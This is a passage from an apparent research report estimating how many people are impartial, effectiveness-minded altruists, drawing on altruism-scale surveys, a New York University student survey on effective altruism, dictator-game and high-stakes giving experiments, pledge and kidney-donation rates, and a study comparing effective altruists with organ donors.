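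The correlation between the two traits was only 0.23. Scores on one scale therefore account for about 5% of the variation in scores on the other, and many people score high on one but low on the other.

### What goes with each trait

The table shows how the two traits correlated with other characteristics and choices among American online workers. The first six rows come from 534 people and the rest from 259 of them. Correlations closer to zero than about 0.09 in the first six rows, or 0.12 in the others, could easily be due to chance.

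| | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Being a woman | 0.12 | −0.21 |
| Political liberalism | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Religiosity | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| Education | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Income | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Empathic concern | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Giving more money instead of keeping it | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Giving to an effective charity over a favourite | 0.29 | 0.26 |
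| Helping statistical victims over one identified victim | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Giving only to the better charity instead of splitting | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Thinking it wrong to donate ineffectively | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Expansive altruism mostly predicted how much people gave, while effectiveness-focus mostly predicted where they gave. Both traits predicted choosing a more effective charity over a favourite one. Expansive altruists were also more empathetic, but effectiveness-focus was unrelated to empathy. In *Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism*, people who had wider moral circles and stronger support for impartial beneficence, as assessed by older measures, also scored higher on expansive altruism. This was true of effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public.

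More educated people scored lower mainly because they agreed less with two statements, one about being willing to switch careers and one about suffering mattering equally across species. Someone who has spent eight years qualifying as a surgeon gives up more by changing careers than someone with no qualifications, so her reluctance doesn't necessarily mean she cares less about others. The researchers had no explanation for the result about species, and warned that patterns among online workers might not hold in the general population.

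In a later survey of students, those who were religious scored higher on expansive altruism (*r* = 0.16), although religion had made no difference among the online workers. Women again scored higher on expansive altruism and men on effectiveness-focus, but both differences were smaller.

Among the online workers, about 19% of men and 8% of women scored at least 5 on both scales. Men made up 73% of these high scorers, compared with 54% of the whole sample. One might expect equal numbers of men and women, because women tend to score higher on one trait and men on the other. Among students who were especially sympathetic to effective altruism, men were only slightly overrepresented, and the difference could have been due to chance.

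### How many people score high on both

The researchers counted the people who reached 4, 5 or 6 on both scales. They repeated this with 96 students recruited through New York University's business school and 226 effective altruists recruited on social media. The table also includes the later survey of 938 New York University students.

| Sample | People | At least 4 on both | At least 5 on both | At least 6 on both |
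|---|---|---|---|---|
| American online workers | 534 | 49% | 14% | 3% |
| New York students, first survey | 96 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| New York students, second survey | 938 | 52% | 12% | 2% |
| Effective altruists | 226 | 95% | 81% | 33% |

The 14% is close to what the averages and the weak correlation imply. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1, about 29.3% of people reach 5 on each scale. If the traits were unrelated, the share who reached 5 on both would be

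0.293 × 0.293 ≈ 9%

and a correlation of 0.23 raises it to about 11%. Most of the remaining gap has a dull explanation. Each score is the average of six whole numbers, so scores move in steps of a sixth, and everyone who lands on exactly 5 counts. Allowing for this brings the prediction to 13%. There is no sign that altruism and effectiveness combine into a distinct type of person. The 14% are roughly the overlap one would expect between two loosely related traits.

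At the highest threshold, the same calculation gives about 1.4%, which is seven or eight of the 534 online workers, but 15 of them reached 6 on both scales. Chance could explain some of the difference, and real answers need not follow a bell curve at the extremes. However, this group would also include any yea-sayers, respondents who strongly agreed with every statement without reading it. Seven or eight yea-sayers, about 1.4% of the sample, would account for the whole difference, and Mercer found that 1% of an opt-in sample were still yea-sayers after screening. All of the highest scorers who answered a question about changing careers to do more good said they were open to it, but both committed altruists and yea-sayers would be expected to say so.

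Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If the online workers were a random sample of some larger population, probably 11% to 17% of that population would reach 5 on both scales, and 1.7% to 4.6% would reach 6. The 6% in the first student survey is only six people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The low figure may also reflect who took part, since 40% of the students were studying business. The students in that survey averaged only 4.1 for expansive altruism, compared with 4.6 in the second survey, which covered students from the whole university.

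A threshold of 6 would exclude two-thirds of effective altruists, so it is too strict for identifying the movement's likely supporters. A threshold of 5 includes most effective altruists, but also many other people. Suppose that one American in a thousand is an effective altruist. If 81% of effective altruists and 14% of everyone else reach 5 on both scales, only about one in 170 of those who reach it would be an effective altruist.

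That could mean that a score of 5 is weak evidence of commitment, or that most people with the right disposition have never heard of the movement. The second survey of New York students was partly an attempt to find out which.

### 938 students in New York

Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, asked New York University students how much they knew about the effective altruism (EA) movement and what they thought of its ideas. Students received $20 for taking part, and the researchers called the study a "Student Values Survey" so the name would not attract EA supporters. They excluded 107 people who failed an attention check or finished in under seven minutes.

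Of the students surveyed, 40.7% said they had heard of effective altruism, but when asked to explain it, only 7.4% clearly showed they knew what it was. About twice as many (14.7%) described themselves as members of the effective altruism community. Most of these self-described members must have misunderstood the question, and perhaps agreed because being both effective and altruistic sounded like a good thing.

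Later in the survey, students read a one-page introduction to the idea that people who want to do good should help as many individuals as possible, count everyone roughly equally, and rely on reason and evidence. On a seven-point scale, 25.0% of students agreed fairly strongly (6 or 7), and the average was 4.8. Students who disagreed often wrote that personal connections should play a part in doing good, that the approach lacked empathy, or that it was too idealistic to work.

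The researchers also identified a group who were especially sympathetic, meaning that they scored at least 5 on all four of these measures:

- expansive altruism
- effectiveness-focus
- agreement with the introduction
- interest in learning more

This group contained 83 students, or 8.8%. Another 28 students reached 5 on both scales but not on both of the other measures. Therefore, about three-quarters of the students who reached 5 on both scales were also interested in the movement and agreed with its ideas, at least after reading a favourable description.

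Only 14.5% of the sympathetic students clearly knew what effective altruism was before the survey. Caviola and colleagues estimate that about 3,800 of the university's students (7.5%) would be very sympathetic to its ideas but do not know about it, so a count of the movement's members would leave out nearly all of them.

The sample was more varied than the first one, but it was not random. Two-thirds of participants joined through a link from another participant, and students could earn extra money by referring others. Friends tend to resemble each other, so 938 students recruited this way provide less information than 938 chosen at random. Computer science students were overrepresented and arts students underrepresented. Members of the university's effective altruism group may also have been about twice as common in the sample as on campus, but this matters little for the main result, because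 only six of the 83 sympathetic students said they belonged to the group. Without them, the share would still be about 8.3%.

### From agreeing to clicking

Caviola and colleagues asked the students what they might do in response to these ideas, then gave them an easy chance to do something.

| What students said or did | Share of all students |
|---|---|
| Could imagine giving 10% of their income to the most effective charities | 62.8% |
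| Could imagine changing career to do the most good | 42.9% |
| Said they were interested in a newsletter | 27.0% |
| Clicked on the link to join it | 2.3% |
| New newsletter subscribers with a university email address | at most 0.2% |

The researchers call the first figure "completely implausible". The students gave up nothing by imagining a donation, and most of them had little income to give away. Signing up for the newsletter took only a minute, and about 250 students said they were interested, but only 22 clicked on the link, and just two people with university email addresses subscribed during the survey period.

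These figures may understate students' interest. Some students may have signed up with a personal address, or skipped the newsletter because they preferred another way to learn more. The researchers also offered a free book, and 5.7% of students clicked on that link. The newsletter of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a high social impact, gained 17 subscribers with university addresses. Many students had just spent twenty minutes on a survey and may have wanted to stop. Joining a newsletter is also an odd measure of altruism, since a student could want to help distant strangers without wanting more email.

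A better test is whether students took their $20 as a gift card or donated it to GiveWell, the charity evaluator. Students with higher scores for expansive altruism were more likely to donate, but the correlation was only 0.11. Effectiveness-focus made no difference. A single yes-or-no choice is a crude measure and tends to produce low correlations, but the result suggests that the scale is poor at predicting who will give up their own money.

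Effectiveness-focus was also only weakly correlated (0.08) with choosing policies expected to save more lives. In three tasks, students chose between policies such as one that would save 1,000 people for certain and one that had a 50% chance of saving 10,000 and would otherwise save nobody. The second saves five times as many on average. Students chose the policy with the higher expected number of lives saved in an average of 1.4 of the three tasks, slightly less than half. Some may have wanted to avoid the risk of saving nobody, which is a reasonable preference. People who agree that one should do the most good can still disagree about what that means when the outcome is uncertain.

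Something similar happened with human extinction. Students read a short introduction that mentioned an estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction this century. Afterwards, about half put the chance at 10% or more, but nearly half of that group did not agree that reducing the risk was among the most important global problems. They may have thought that nothing could be done about it, or given a number they didn't really believe. But some may simply not have drawn the conclusion that someone focused on the number of lives at stake would draw.

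### A guess at the number who would act

One reader who commented on the survey tried to estimate how many sympathetic students would eventually do something substantial. The reader supposed that 5% of them would be willing and able to take major action, such as building a career around effective altruism:

8.8% × 5% ≈ 0.4%

The 5% figure is a guess, and the estimated share of all students changes in proportion to it. That share would be 0.9% if 10% of sympathisers would act, and 0.09% if only 1% would. The commenter applied the estimate to students at the top forty English-speaking universities, so even if it is right, it does not describe the general public.

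Another commenter would be surprised if more than 5% of people who took an introductory course in effective altruism switched to a high-impact career. This is also a guess, but people who complete a course have shown more interest than people who fill in a questionnaire. If both commenters are right about the 5% figure, it should be an upper limit for the students.

But the number who change careers may be well below the number who want to. Someone might apply for several jobs that would let her do a lot of good, get none of them, and take a different kind of job. Others may donate instead. An estimate of how many people would use a large fortune to do the most good should include those who were willing to act but could not get the right job.

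A third commenter suspected that most people help only when they give up very little by doing so, and that a small, separate group would dedicate their lives to helping. The bell-shaped scores don't rule this out, because although they show that attitudes vary smoothly, a small difference in attitude might separate people who do a great deal from people who do nothing.

### Objections to the scales

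One critic objected to how the researchers chose the statements for their scales. The researchers kept statements that predicted interest in effective altruism, then reported that the scales predicted that interest. The critic argued that a statement can be a good predictor without measuring the intended trait, and that choosing statements this way can make the trait look more predictive than it is. The critic informally reanalyzed the researchers' data and found some signs of this. A fairer test would use a scale that someone else designed to measure a similar trait.

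The developers collected new data after their first selection, so chance patterns in the original sample can't explain all the later results. But some of the correlations arise partly because people give similar answers to similar questions. Expansive altruism correlated at 0.49 with openness to changing careers, and one of the six statements that measure it is about changing careers. Effectiveness-focus correlated at 0.40 with thinking it wrong to donate ineffectively, and one of its statements is nearly the same.

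The developers anticipated part of this objection, writing that they wanted to find the attitudes that explain why some people find effective altruism appealing, not to define it. That aim is sensible for a movement looking for recruits, but it is a problem for counting impartial, scope-sensitive altruists, because people can be altruistic in ways that don't draw them to effective altruism. The organ donors whom Law and colleagues studied scored lower than the public on effectiveness-focus but chose effective charities more often in a donation task.

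The expansive altruism scale seems to measure both a wish to help distant people and a belief that one ought to. Three of its statements are about what the respondent wants or would do, one is about what people in rich countries should do, and two are about whose interests matter. A middling score could therefore come from someone who thinks morality demands a great deal but doesn't intend to comply, or from someone who gives generously without thinking that anybody has to.

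Another problem is that agreeing raises the score on all twelve statements. The developers acknowledge that a tendency to agree with any statement, and the wish to look good, may have inflated the averages. The tendency to agree would also raise the correlation between the two scales, since people who agree with everything score high on both. If it accounts for much of the 0.23 correlation, the true share of people above 5 on both scales could be lower even if the average scores were accurate. Reversing half the statements, so that disagreeing raises the score, would make people who agree with everything easier to spot.

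Self-report causes other errors. The developers of the expansive altruism scale warn that it may score self-deceiving people too high and humble people too low. A woman who already donates a fifth of her salary may hesitate to say that she would make large sacrifices, because she knows what sacrifices are like. The scales would also be easy to fake in a job application or anywhere else people have something to gain. A Dutch effective altruism group put the questions on the application form for its introductory course, and 51% of 110 applicants scored at least 5 on both scales. People who choose to apply would probably score higher than the public anyway, but they also had a reason to give the answers they thought the group wanted.

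A reader asked one of the developers which figure best described the number of potential effective altruists. He thought the online sample's 14% was closer than the business school's 6% to the share of Americans who would reach 5 on both scales, because the online sample was larger and more representative. For the share who find the ideas appealing and are likely to become highly engaged later, he preferred 6%, though he thought even this was probably too high.

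His reasons were that saying one would change careers is much easier than doing it, that bias had probably inflated the scores, and that many of the careers the movement recommends require unusual ability and conscientiousness. The first two suggest that there are fewer committed altruists than the scales indicate. The third does not, because someone may be fully committed and still lack the skills for a particular career. Lacking those skills would matter much less for a person who already controlled a fortune and could pay others to do the work. The 6% is the share of 96 students who passed the threshold, and the developer used it as a rough guess about something else, so it should not be read as a measurement of commitment.

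### Larger and more representative surveys

No survey of a representative national sample seems to have used both scales. The closest evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the population on age, sex, income, education, politics and other characteristics. It asked about awareness of effective altruism and attitudes towards it, but not about expansive altruism or effectiveness-focus.

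Among people who had not heard of effective altruism, 57% responded positively to a short description, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description explained that effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future. Approval was slightly lower than in a similar survey in 2024. It was higher among Democrats (67%) than Republicans (50%), and women were more positive than the population as a whole.

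These numbers measure opinions of a movement, so they are weak evidence of how many people share its priorities. Most people probably think well of lifeboat crews without wanting to join one. The description didn't mention giving up a favourite charity or a comfortable career, sacrifices that are at least mentioned in the two scales. It is therefore unsurprising that 57% approved of the movement while 14% scored above 5 on both scales, although the two samples are not directly comparable.

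The survey also shows how hard it is to measure anything rare by asking people about it. About 12% of Americans would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but Rethink Priorities estimates from people's own explanations that only 1–2% really have, and fewer than 1% by a stricter standard. In the same survey, 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. As with the New York students, an open question exposed most of the false claims. An equivalent check for altruism is harder to design, because writing a sentence about making sacrifices for strangers doesn't prove that a person would make them.

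## Giving up something for strangers: what behaviour shows

Most people will give up a few dollars for a stranger, even when nobody will know who gave it. With larger sums they give away a smaller fraction, and hardly anyone gives everything. Very few people make sacrifices as large as pledging a tenth of their income or donating a kidney to a stranger. How common altruism looks therefore depends on how much people have to give up.

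### Dictator games

In a dictator game, a researcher gives one participant some money and asks how much, if any, she wants to give another participant. The recipient can't refuse the money or return the favour, and usually neither participant learns who the other is. A purely selfish player would keep everything.

In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of more than a hundred dictator game experiments, players gave away about 28% of the money on average, and a little over a third gave nothing. Players often have $10 or less to divide, according to the online magazine Big Think.

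Giving also depends on what else players are allowed to do. In some versions, they can also take money from the other person. Engel found that this option made no significant difference, but FORRT's *Dictator games* records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and found that it did, though his other results held up. In an experiment by John List, far fewer players gave anything when they could also take. If a woman gives $2 when the meanest thing she can do is keep all $10, but nothing when she could also take the other player's money, she probably cares more about not being mean than about the other player having $2.

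### When the stakes rise

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked participants what fraction of a lottery prize they would donate to charity if they won. The prize was €5 for 177 people, €100 for 168 and €1,000 for 171. The fraction fell as the prize grew, but people still committed about 20% of the €1,000 prize, which was roughly a month's pay for someone their age. They decided before the draw, and only winners would have to give anything up, which may have made it easier to be generous.

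About as many people shared half the prize at €1,000 as at €5. But giving away the whole prize, the most common choice in many small-stakes charity experiments, disappeared at €1,000.

Someone who gives away all of a €5 prize seems to value a euro for the charity more than the first extra euro for herself. If so, she should also give away all of a €1,000 prize, because the first euro she could keep is worth the same to her either way, and the charity can presumably use the thousandth euro about as well as the fifth. But nobody offered €1,000 gave it all away, so the people who gave away €5 can't have been reasoning like this. More likely, €5 was too little to be worth keeping. Small-stakes experiments therefore overestimate how many people value strangers as much as themselves.

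*Altruism costs*, a Swedish study, found that people were less willing to donate 600 kronor than 50, whether the money was real or imaginary. The total that the charity would receive also affected their choices, but the estimated effect was less than half as strong when the money was real. When people have to pay, they may therefore give less weight to how much good their donation would do.

### Sorting people into types

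An average gift of 28% could come from everyone giving a little or from a few people giving a lot. To find out how people differ, economists have each participant make many choices and look for groups who choose alike.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, studied 815 Swiss voters who broadly matched the French- and German-speaking electorate in age, sex, region, income and education. Participants divided money between themselves and an anonymous participant in the same study. In one choice, a participant could take 21.25 francs and leave the other person 13.75, or give up 2.50 francs so that both got 18.75. (A franc was worth about a dollar.) The participant could also give up more, keeping as little as 16.25 francs and leaving the other person 23.75. In other choices, the two payoffs rose and fell together, so a participant could give up money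 to make a better-off person poorer. The researchers paid out one choice at random. An algorithm then sorted people into three types based on 14 of their decisions, without the number of types being set in advance.

| Type | Share | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 50.8% | Pays to help someone worse off, and to bring down someone better off |
| Altruistic | 34.4% | Pays to help someone worse off, but not to bring anyone down |
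| Predominantly selfish | 14.8% | Takes as much as possible |

About 85% of these voters were therefore willing to give up money for someone worse off. But most of the altruistic group typically stopped at an equal split, even though a person who gave the other player's interests the same weight as her own would often have given more. In the example above, each franc she gives up provides two for the other person, so she should choose 16.25 francs for herself and 23.75 for him, even if the benefit of money is logarithmic and she considers only the money in the experiment. If each franc she gave up had provided only half a franc, she would have had much less reason to give anything. Always choosing the equal split suggests a concern for fairness between the two players more than an equal concern for both.

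The equal split may also have attracted people because it was the middle one of seven options and easy to spot. This could make the types look more distinct than they are. Even so, the types predicted support for redistributive policies outside the game. Among people with above-median incomes, the inequality-averse supported these policies by 0.57 standard deviations more than the selfish did, and the altruistic by 0.43 more. The policies would have helped other people in Switzerland, so supporting them doesn't show concern for foreigners.

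In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2018), Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk also found three types, but different ones. They estimated how much 174 Swiss university students would pay to increase another player's payoff by a dollar, both when the students were ahead of that player and when they were behind.

| Type | Share | Pays when ahead | Pays when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
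| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | no significant amount | 78 cents to *reduce* the other's payoff by a dollar |

These amounts are roughly the altruism weights in Cappelen and colleagues' equation, where 1 means that another person's benefit matters as much as one's own. The strong altruists come close to 1 when they have more than the other person, but not when they have less. Diminishing returns can't explain much of the drop, because being a few francs behind in a game is almost no evidence of who is richer in real life.

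The types were stable over time and predicted behaviour in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each student did. No purely selfish type emerged, although simulations suggested the method would have found one if it existed. Bruhin and colleagues warn against dismissing the moderate altruists, because everyday life offers many chances to help with little sacrifice, such as giving directions to a stranger.

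The share of people who count as altruistic is therefore 34% in one study and 90% in the other. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since earlier research found less inequality aversion among young and highly educated people. About two-thirds of the 3,500 people in a German study cited by Bruhin and colleagues were inequality-averse. The two studies also offered people different choices and used different statistical methods, and the 90% includes people who would pay only 15 cents to give someone a dollar.

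Neither figure is an estimate of how many people are impartial across the world. The recipient was another participant in a Swiss study, and nobody had to choose between that person and a relative, or between a compatriot and a foreigner. There was only one recipient, so the number of people helped couldn't affect anyone's choice. Someone who gives up 2.50 francs to make things fair with a fellow participant might never give money to people abroad.

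A rough calculation suggests that most people's altruism weights for distant strangers are much lower than the ones in these experiments. Suppose that the benefit of money is logarithmic, and that a donor can pass money at no cost to people living on $1,000 a year. If her altruism weight for them is *a*, she should keep giving until her own yearly spending is down to

$1,000 / *a*

If she gave poor strangers a weight of 0.15, as moderate altruists do when they are ahead, she would live on about $6,700 a year. Almost nobody in a rich country does this by choice. Someone who spends $40,000 a year on herself behaves as if her weight for poor strangers were at most 0.025. She may care more than that and doubt that her money would reach them, but only a great deal of doubt would explain spending that much with a weight of 0.15.

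### A gift of $10,000

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of what people do with sudden wealth. Two wealthy donors gave $2 million to strangers, and the study examined how 200 recipients in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States spent $10,000 each. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on donations to charity.

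The first figure is weak evidence of impartiality, because it includes money spent on friends and family. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment, explains in TED's *How much happiness can 2 million USD buy?* (2024) that taking friends out to dinner counted as benefiting others. Big Think adds that some of this spending, such as paying for a shared holiday, also benefited the participants.

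The $1,700 is only a rough guide to how much went to strangers. One participant gave away the whole $10,000 in $500 grants to people in her community, for projects that included a mural and a free food stand. Another gave $1,500 to the family of a friend who had died. Charitable donations may also have gone to organisations that participants already belonged to. Even a gift to a complete stranger nearby shows only part of what impartiality requires.

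Since participants gave an average of 17% of the money to charity, at most 34% of them can have given half or more. The share would be that high only if those people gave exactly half and everyone else gave nothing, so the true share was probably much smaller. Giving at least half is roughly the kind of threshold that Forethought uses, except that Forethought also requires people to be trying to promote the good as a whole.

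Seventeen percent is still several times what people normally give out of their income. There are several reasons to think that a random sample of people with lasting wealth would give less:

- **Who took part.** Chris Anderson, the head of TED, recruited participants with a tweet inviting people to join an experiment that might be stressful or life-changing. He did not mention money, so people didn't sign up for the $10,000. But followers of an organisation that promotes ideas for improving the world, who also have time for a mysterious experiment, may be more generous than average.
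- **Where the money came from.** It was an unexpected gift, and participants knew that someone had just been very generous to them. Dunn thinks this mattered. People may feel freer to give away a windfall than money they have earned, or may want to pass on the kindness.
- **What they could do with it.** According to Big Think, they had to spend all of it within three months and could not save or invest any. Someone who would have put $8,000 into a pension had to find another use for it, and giving some away was an obvious one.
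- **Who was watching.** Everyone reported their spending to the researchers.

The researchers tested whether a wider audience made people more generous. Half the participants had to post about their spending on Twitter, while the other half had to keep it largely private. Contrary to the prediction, both groups spent similar amounts on others. For charity alone, Big Think reports 23% in the public group and 15% in the private one, a difference just short of statistical significance. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of publicity on donations. The private group also still had the researchers as an audience.

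Participants in richer and poorer countries spent similar shares of the gift on others, even though it was worth about 10% of a year's income in the richer countries and 125% in the poorer ones. People in richer countries gave more to charity, while those in poorer countries presumably spent more on people they knew. Someone in Kenya may have relatives who need the money as badly as any stranger, so favouring them is weaker evidence of partiality than it would be in Canada.

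Ten thousand dollars is also too little to show what people would do with a fortune. It can pay for a new kitchen or clear a debt, and many participants must have had unmet needs of their own. Someone with $10 billion would soon have met all such needs, but she might also come to see the money as her own more than participants in a three-month experiment did.

### Pledges, kidneys and gifts abroad

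Records of what people give up in real life avoid the artificiality of experiments. Giving What We Can, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. Roughly 10,000 people have signed. The world has more than five billion adults, so about one in half a million has taken the pledge.

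Kidney donations to strangers are similarly rare. In the United States, a few hundred of some 260 million adults make one each year. At 400 a year, that is one adult in 650,000. This counts only one year's donors, whereas the pledge figure includes everyone who has signed so far. If the rate held for 50 years of adult life, about one American in 13,000 would eventually donate a kidney to a stranger.

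Gifts abroad are more common but make up a small part of charitable giving. Roughly one dollar in twenty that Americans donate goes to organisations that work on international affairs. If total donations are about 2% of gross domestic product, as Schubert and Caviola report, these gifts come to about 0.1% of GDP. The figure leaves out some money that churches send abroad, and it doesn't show how many people give. An impartial donor may also have good reasons to give at home, for example to a university laboratory working on a malaria vaccine.

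The pledge count misses people who give a tenth or more without signing a pledge, although many of them give it to their own church. It also includes people who signed and later stopped giving.

### Correcting for people who never had the chance

All these counts leave out people who would have acted if they had known about the option or been able to take it. If everyone who is willing acts when she gets the chance, then

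share who act = share who are willing × share of the willing who have the chance

The second factor can be very small. Few people have heard of the 10% pledge, and a cleaner with three children may not be able to afford it. Many people don't know that they can give a kidney to a stranger, and others live in countries where hospitals don't allow it.

We can roughly correct the pledge figure for how few people know what effective altruism is. Suppose that nearly all the signatories live in rich countries, which have about a billion adults, and that 1–2% of those adults know what effective altruism is, as Rethink Priorities estimates for Americans. Then 10 to 20 million people know about the movement, and between one in 2,000 and one in 1,000 of them have signed. If those people were typical of adults in rich countries, 0.05–0.1% of all adults there would sign if they knew about it.

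This estimate could be wrong in either direction. People who would like effective altruism are more likely to have come across it, which would make the figure too high. But many who know of it have never seriously considered the pledge or can't afford it, which would make the figure too low. Some also give generously without pledging. The true share who would commit a tenth of their income to the most effective charities could plausibly be several times higher.

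The share of people who would take the pledge would still be far below the survey figures. In the New York survey, 62.8% of students could imagine giving 10% to the most effective charities, and 12% scored at least 5 on both scales. If about 0.1% would take the pledge, that is at most one in 120 of the high scorers. Ignorance can't explain the gap, because the calculation already allows for it.

Surveys overstate this kind of altruism and records understate it, so the share of people willing to give up a tenth of their income in ordinary life probably lies between the two estimates, and on this evidence much closer to the one from records. But someone can fail the 10% test without being indifferent to strangers. Suppose a woman's altruism weight for people living on $1,000 a year is only 0.001. By the earlier calculation, she would give them nothing until her spending reached $1 million a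 year. On a salary of $60,000 she would never appear in any record of costly altruism, but on $1 billion a year she would give away 99.9% of her income, as long as there were still enough people that poor.

Few real billionaires give away anything close to that share, so this simple model leaves something out. They may feel they need more as they get richer, or they may hardly think about distant strangers. The same could be true of anyone who became that rich, and we can't tell from what people give up out of a salary how many would be different.

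## The traits of people who help impartially and effectively

If people who make large sacrifices for strangers have recognisable traits, researchers could look for those traits in people who have never had the chance to make one. Most of the evidence comes from effective altruists and people who have donated an organ to a stranger. Both groups are unusually generous, but their personalities are quite different.

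### The case against empathy

Psychologists disagree about whether empathy makes people more impartial or less. The best-known critic of empathy is Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion* (2016). He objects to relying on shared feelings as a moral guide, not to caring about other people. A nurse can want a frightened child to get better without feeling frightened herself, and her calm may help her do her job better.

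As Law and colleagues summarise the critics' argument, people feel empathy more easily for friends, relatives and people like themselves than for distant strangers, and more for one person with a name and a face than for a crowd. Their feelings also don't grow in proportion to the number of people in need. Someone who gives wherever she feels the most will therefore neglect the people she could help most, so the critics would rather she worked out where her help would do the most good. Caviola and colleagues similarly write that many charity donors see giving as a matter of personal preference and so choose causes for their emotional appeal.

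Later studies weakened part of the evidence for this argument by finding that the preference for identified victims is tiny or nonexistent. The evidence that people neglect numbers is much stronger.

Defenders of empathy reply that reasoning can tell someone where to give but may not make her want to give. In many experiments, inducing empathy for a stranger made people more willing to help. Reasoning can be biased too, because people find arguments that favour themselves, their friends or their country. Law and colleagues think that empathy motivates people to help and that the bias has other sources, such as whom people pay attention to. They point to brain studies in which organ donors responded unusually strongly to strangers' suffering.

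### Effective altruists and organ donors

Law and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing effective altruists, organ donors and members of the public. They recruited the effective altruists through the movement's online forums and Peter Singer's Twitter account. The donors had all given a kidney and belonged to a network that a university laboratory maintains. The public group came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and resembled the altruists in nationality, age and gender.

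Both groups of altruists reported giving away a much larger share of their income than the public did and volunteering more than twice as much. The effective altruists gave an average of 15.6% of their income, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so many of them must have given much less than the average.

In a social discounting task, participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, who could be anyone from a close friend to a stranger. Effective altruists and organ donors were both more generous than the public, and the organ donors were the most generous. The effective altruists weren't necessarily more selfish than the donors, because one of them might keep $50 to send to a malaria charity rather than give $80 to an acquaintance who doesn't need it.

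In a donation task, participants made 16 choices between effective and ineffective causes. Both groups of altruists chose the effective cause more often than the public did. They also thought more highly of people who chose to do more good for distant strangers rather than less good for someone close to them.

The organ donors' choices are surprising because the donors had scored lower than the public on the effectiveness-focus scale. Law and colleagues suggest that donors may care about effectiveness intuitively without endorsing it as a principle. The scale's wording may also explain some of the difference, since someone can pick the charity that saves more lives but dislike the statement that helping a large group should usually come before helping a small one, even if that seems unfair. A count based on the scale would miss some people who choose effectively.

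### Who reasons and who feels

The table shows how the altruists compared with the public on the main measures of empathy and reasoning.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people in trouble | No clear difference | Higher |
| Awareness of one's own emotions | No clear difference | Higher |
| Psychopathic traits | No clear difference | Lower |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Lower | No clear difference |
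| Empathy for outsiders | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | Higher | No clear difference |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | Higher | Lower |
| Other reasoning problems | Higher | Higher |
| Open-minded thinking | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The organ donors did worse than the public on this test but better on a set of harder problems that depend less on resisting a tempting answer, so their lower score doesn't mean they reason poorly. The effective altruists did well on both, though some may have seen the problems before, since books and websites about human irrationality often discuss them.

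These results suggest that people can give away a lot of money without being unusually empathetic, and can donate a kidney without being unusually good at resisting tempting wrong answers. The comparison can't show which trait matters more in ordinary people, because both groups of altruists are so unusual.

### What predicts helping within each group

Law and colleagues therefore also looked for differences within each group. They combined several measures into one score for empathy and another for reasoning, then tested whether each score predicted seven kinds of altruistic attitude or behaviour after accounting for the other score. Across the three groups, this made 21 tests for each trait. Empathy predicted more altruism in nine tests and reasoning in seven. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests.

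People with more empathy also scored higher on expansive altruism in all three groups. Among effective altruists and organ donors, both traits were associated with choosing effective charities, but neither clearly predicted those choices among the public. More empathetic members of the public gave away more of their income and were more generous in the social discounting task, while better reasoners had a higher opinion of people who put effectiveness ahead of closeness. This resembles the earlier result from American online workers, whose empathy was strongly related to expansive altruism but not to effectiveness-focus.

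Effective altruists with higher reasoning scores reported donating a smaller share of their income and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suspect that good reasoners think more about what else they could do with the money. Another possibility is that some of them were students or planned to give later in their careers.

The researchers also tested whether empathy and reasoning work better together. Among the public, better reasoning went with a stronger effectiveness-focus in empathetic people and a weaker one in unempathetic people. In two other cases, empathy mattered most for people with low reasoning scores, as if one trait made up for a lack of the other. These tests were exploratory, and only five of 21 were significant, so it's too early to conclude that the combination has an effect of its own.

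The study is good evidence against the idea that empathetic people are less impartial. Higher empathy scores never significantly predicted less altruism in these tests. But the score averages four questionnaires, which measure concern for people in trouble, awareness of one's own emotions and two kinds of psychopathic traits. None of them measures how strongly someone shares another person's pain. Bloom could accept that concerned people who aren't ruthless do more for strangers, since he recommends compassion. The researchers excluded the questionnaire about empathy for outsiders, the one closest to Bloom's worry about bias, because it was only weakly related to the others.

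Bloom's argument is also partly about individual decisions. An empathetic woman may give more than other people over her lifetime and still choose the wrong charity whenever a sad photograph moves her. To test this, researchers would have to change how much empathy people feel just before they choose between helping someone close to them and someone distant whom they could help more. Law and colleagues also call for such experiments.

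### Loyalty to family and loyalty to a group

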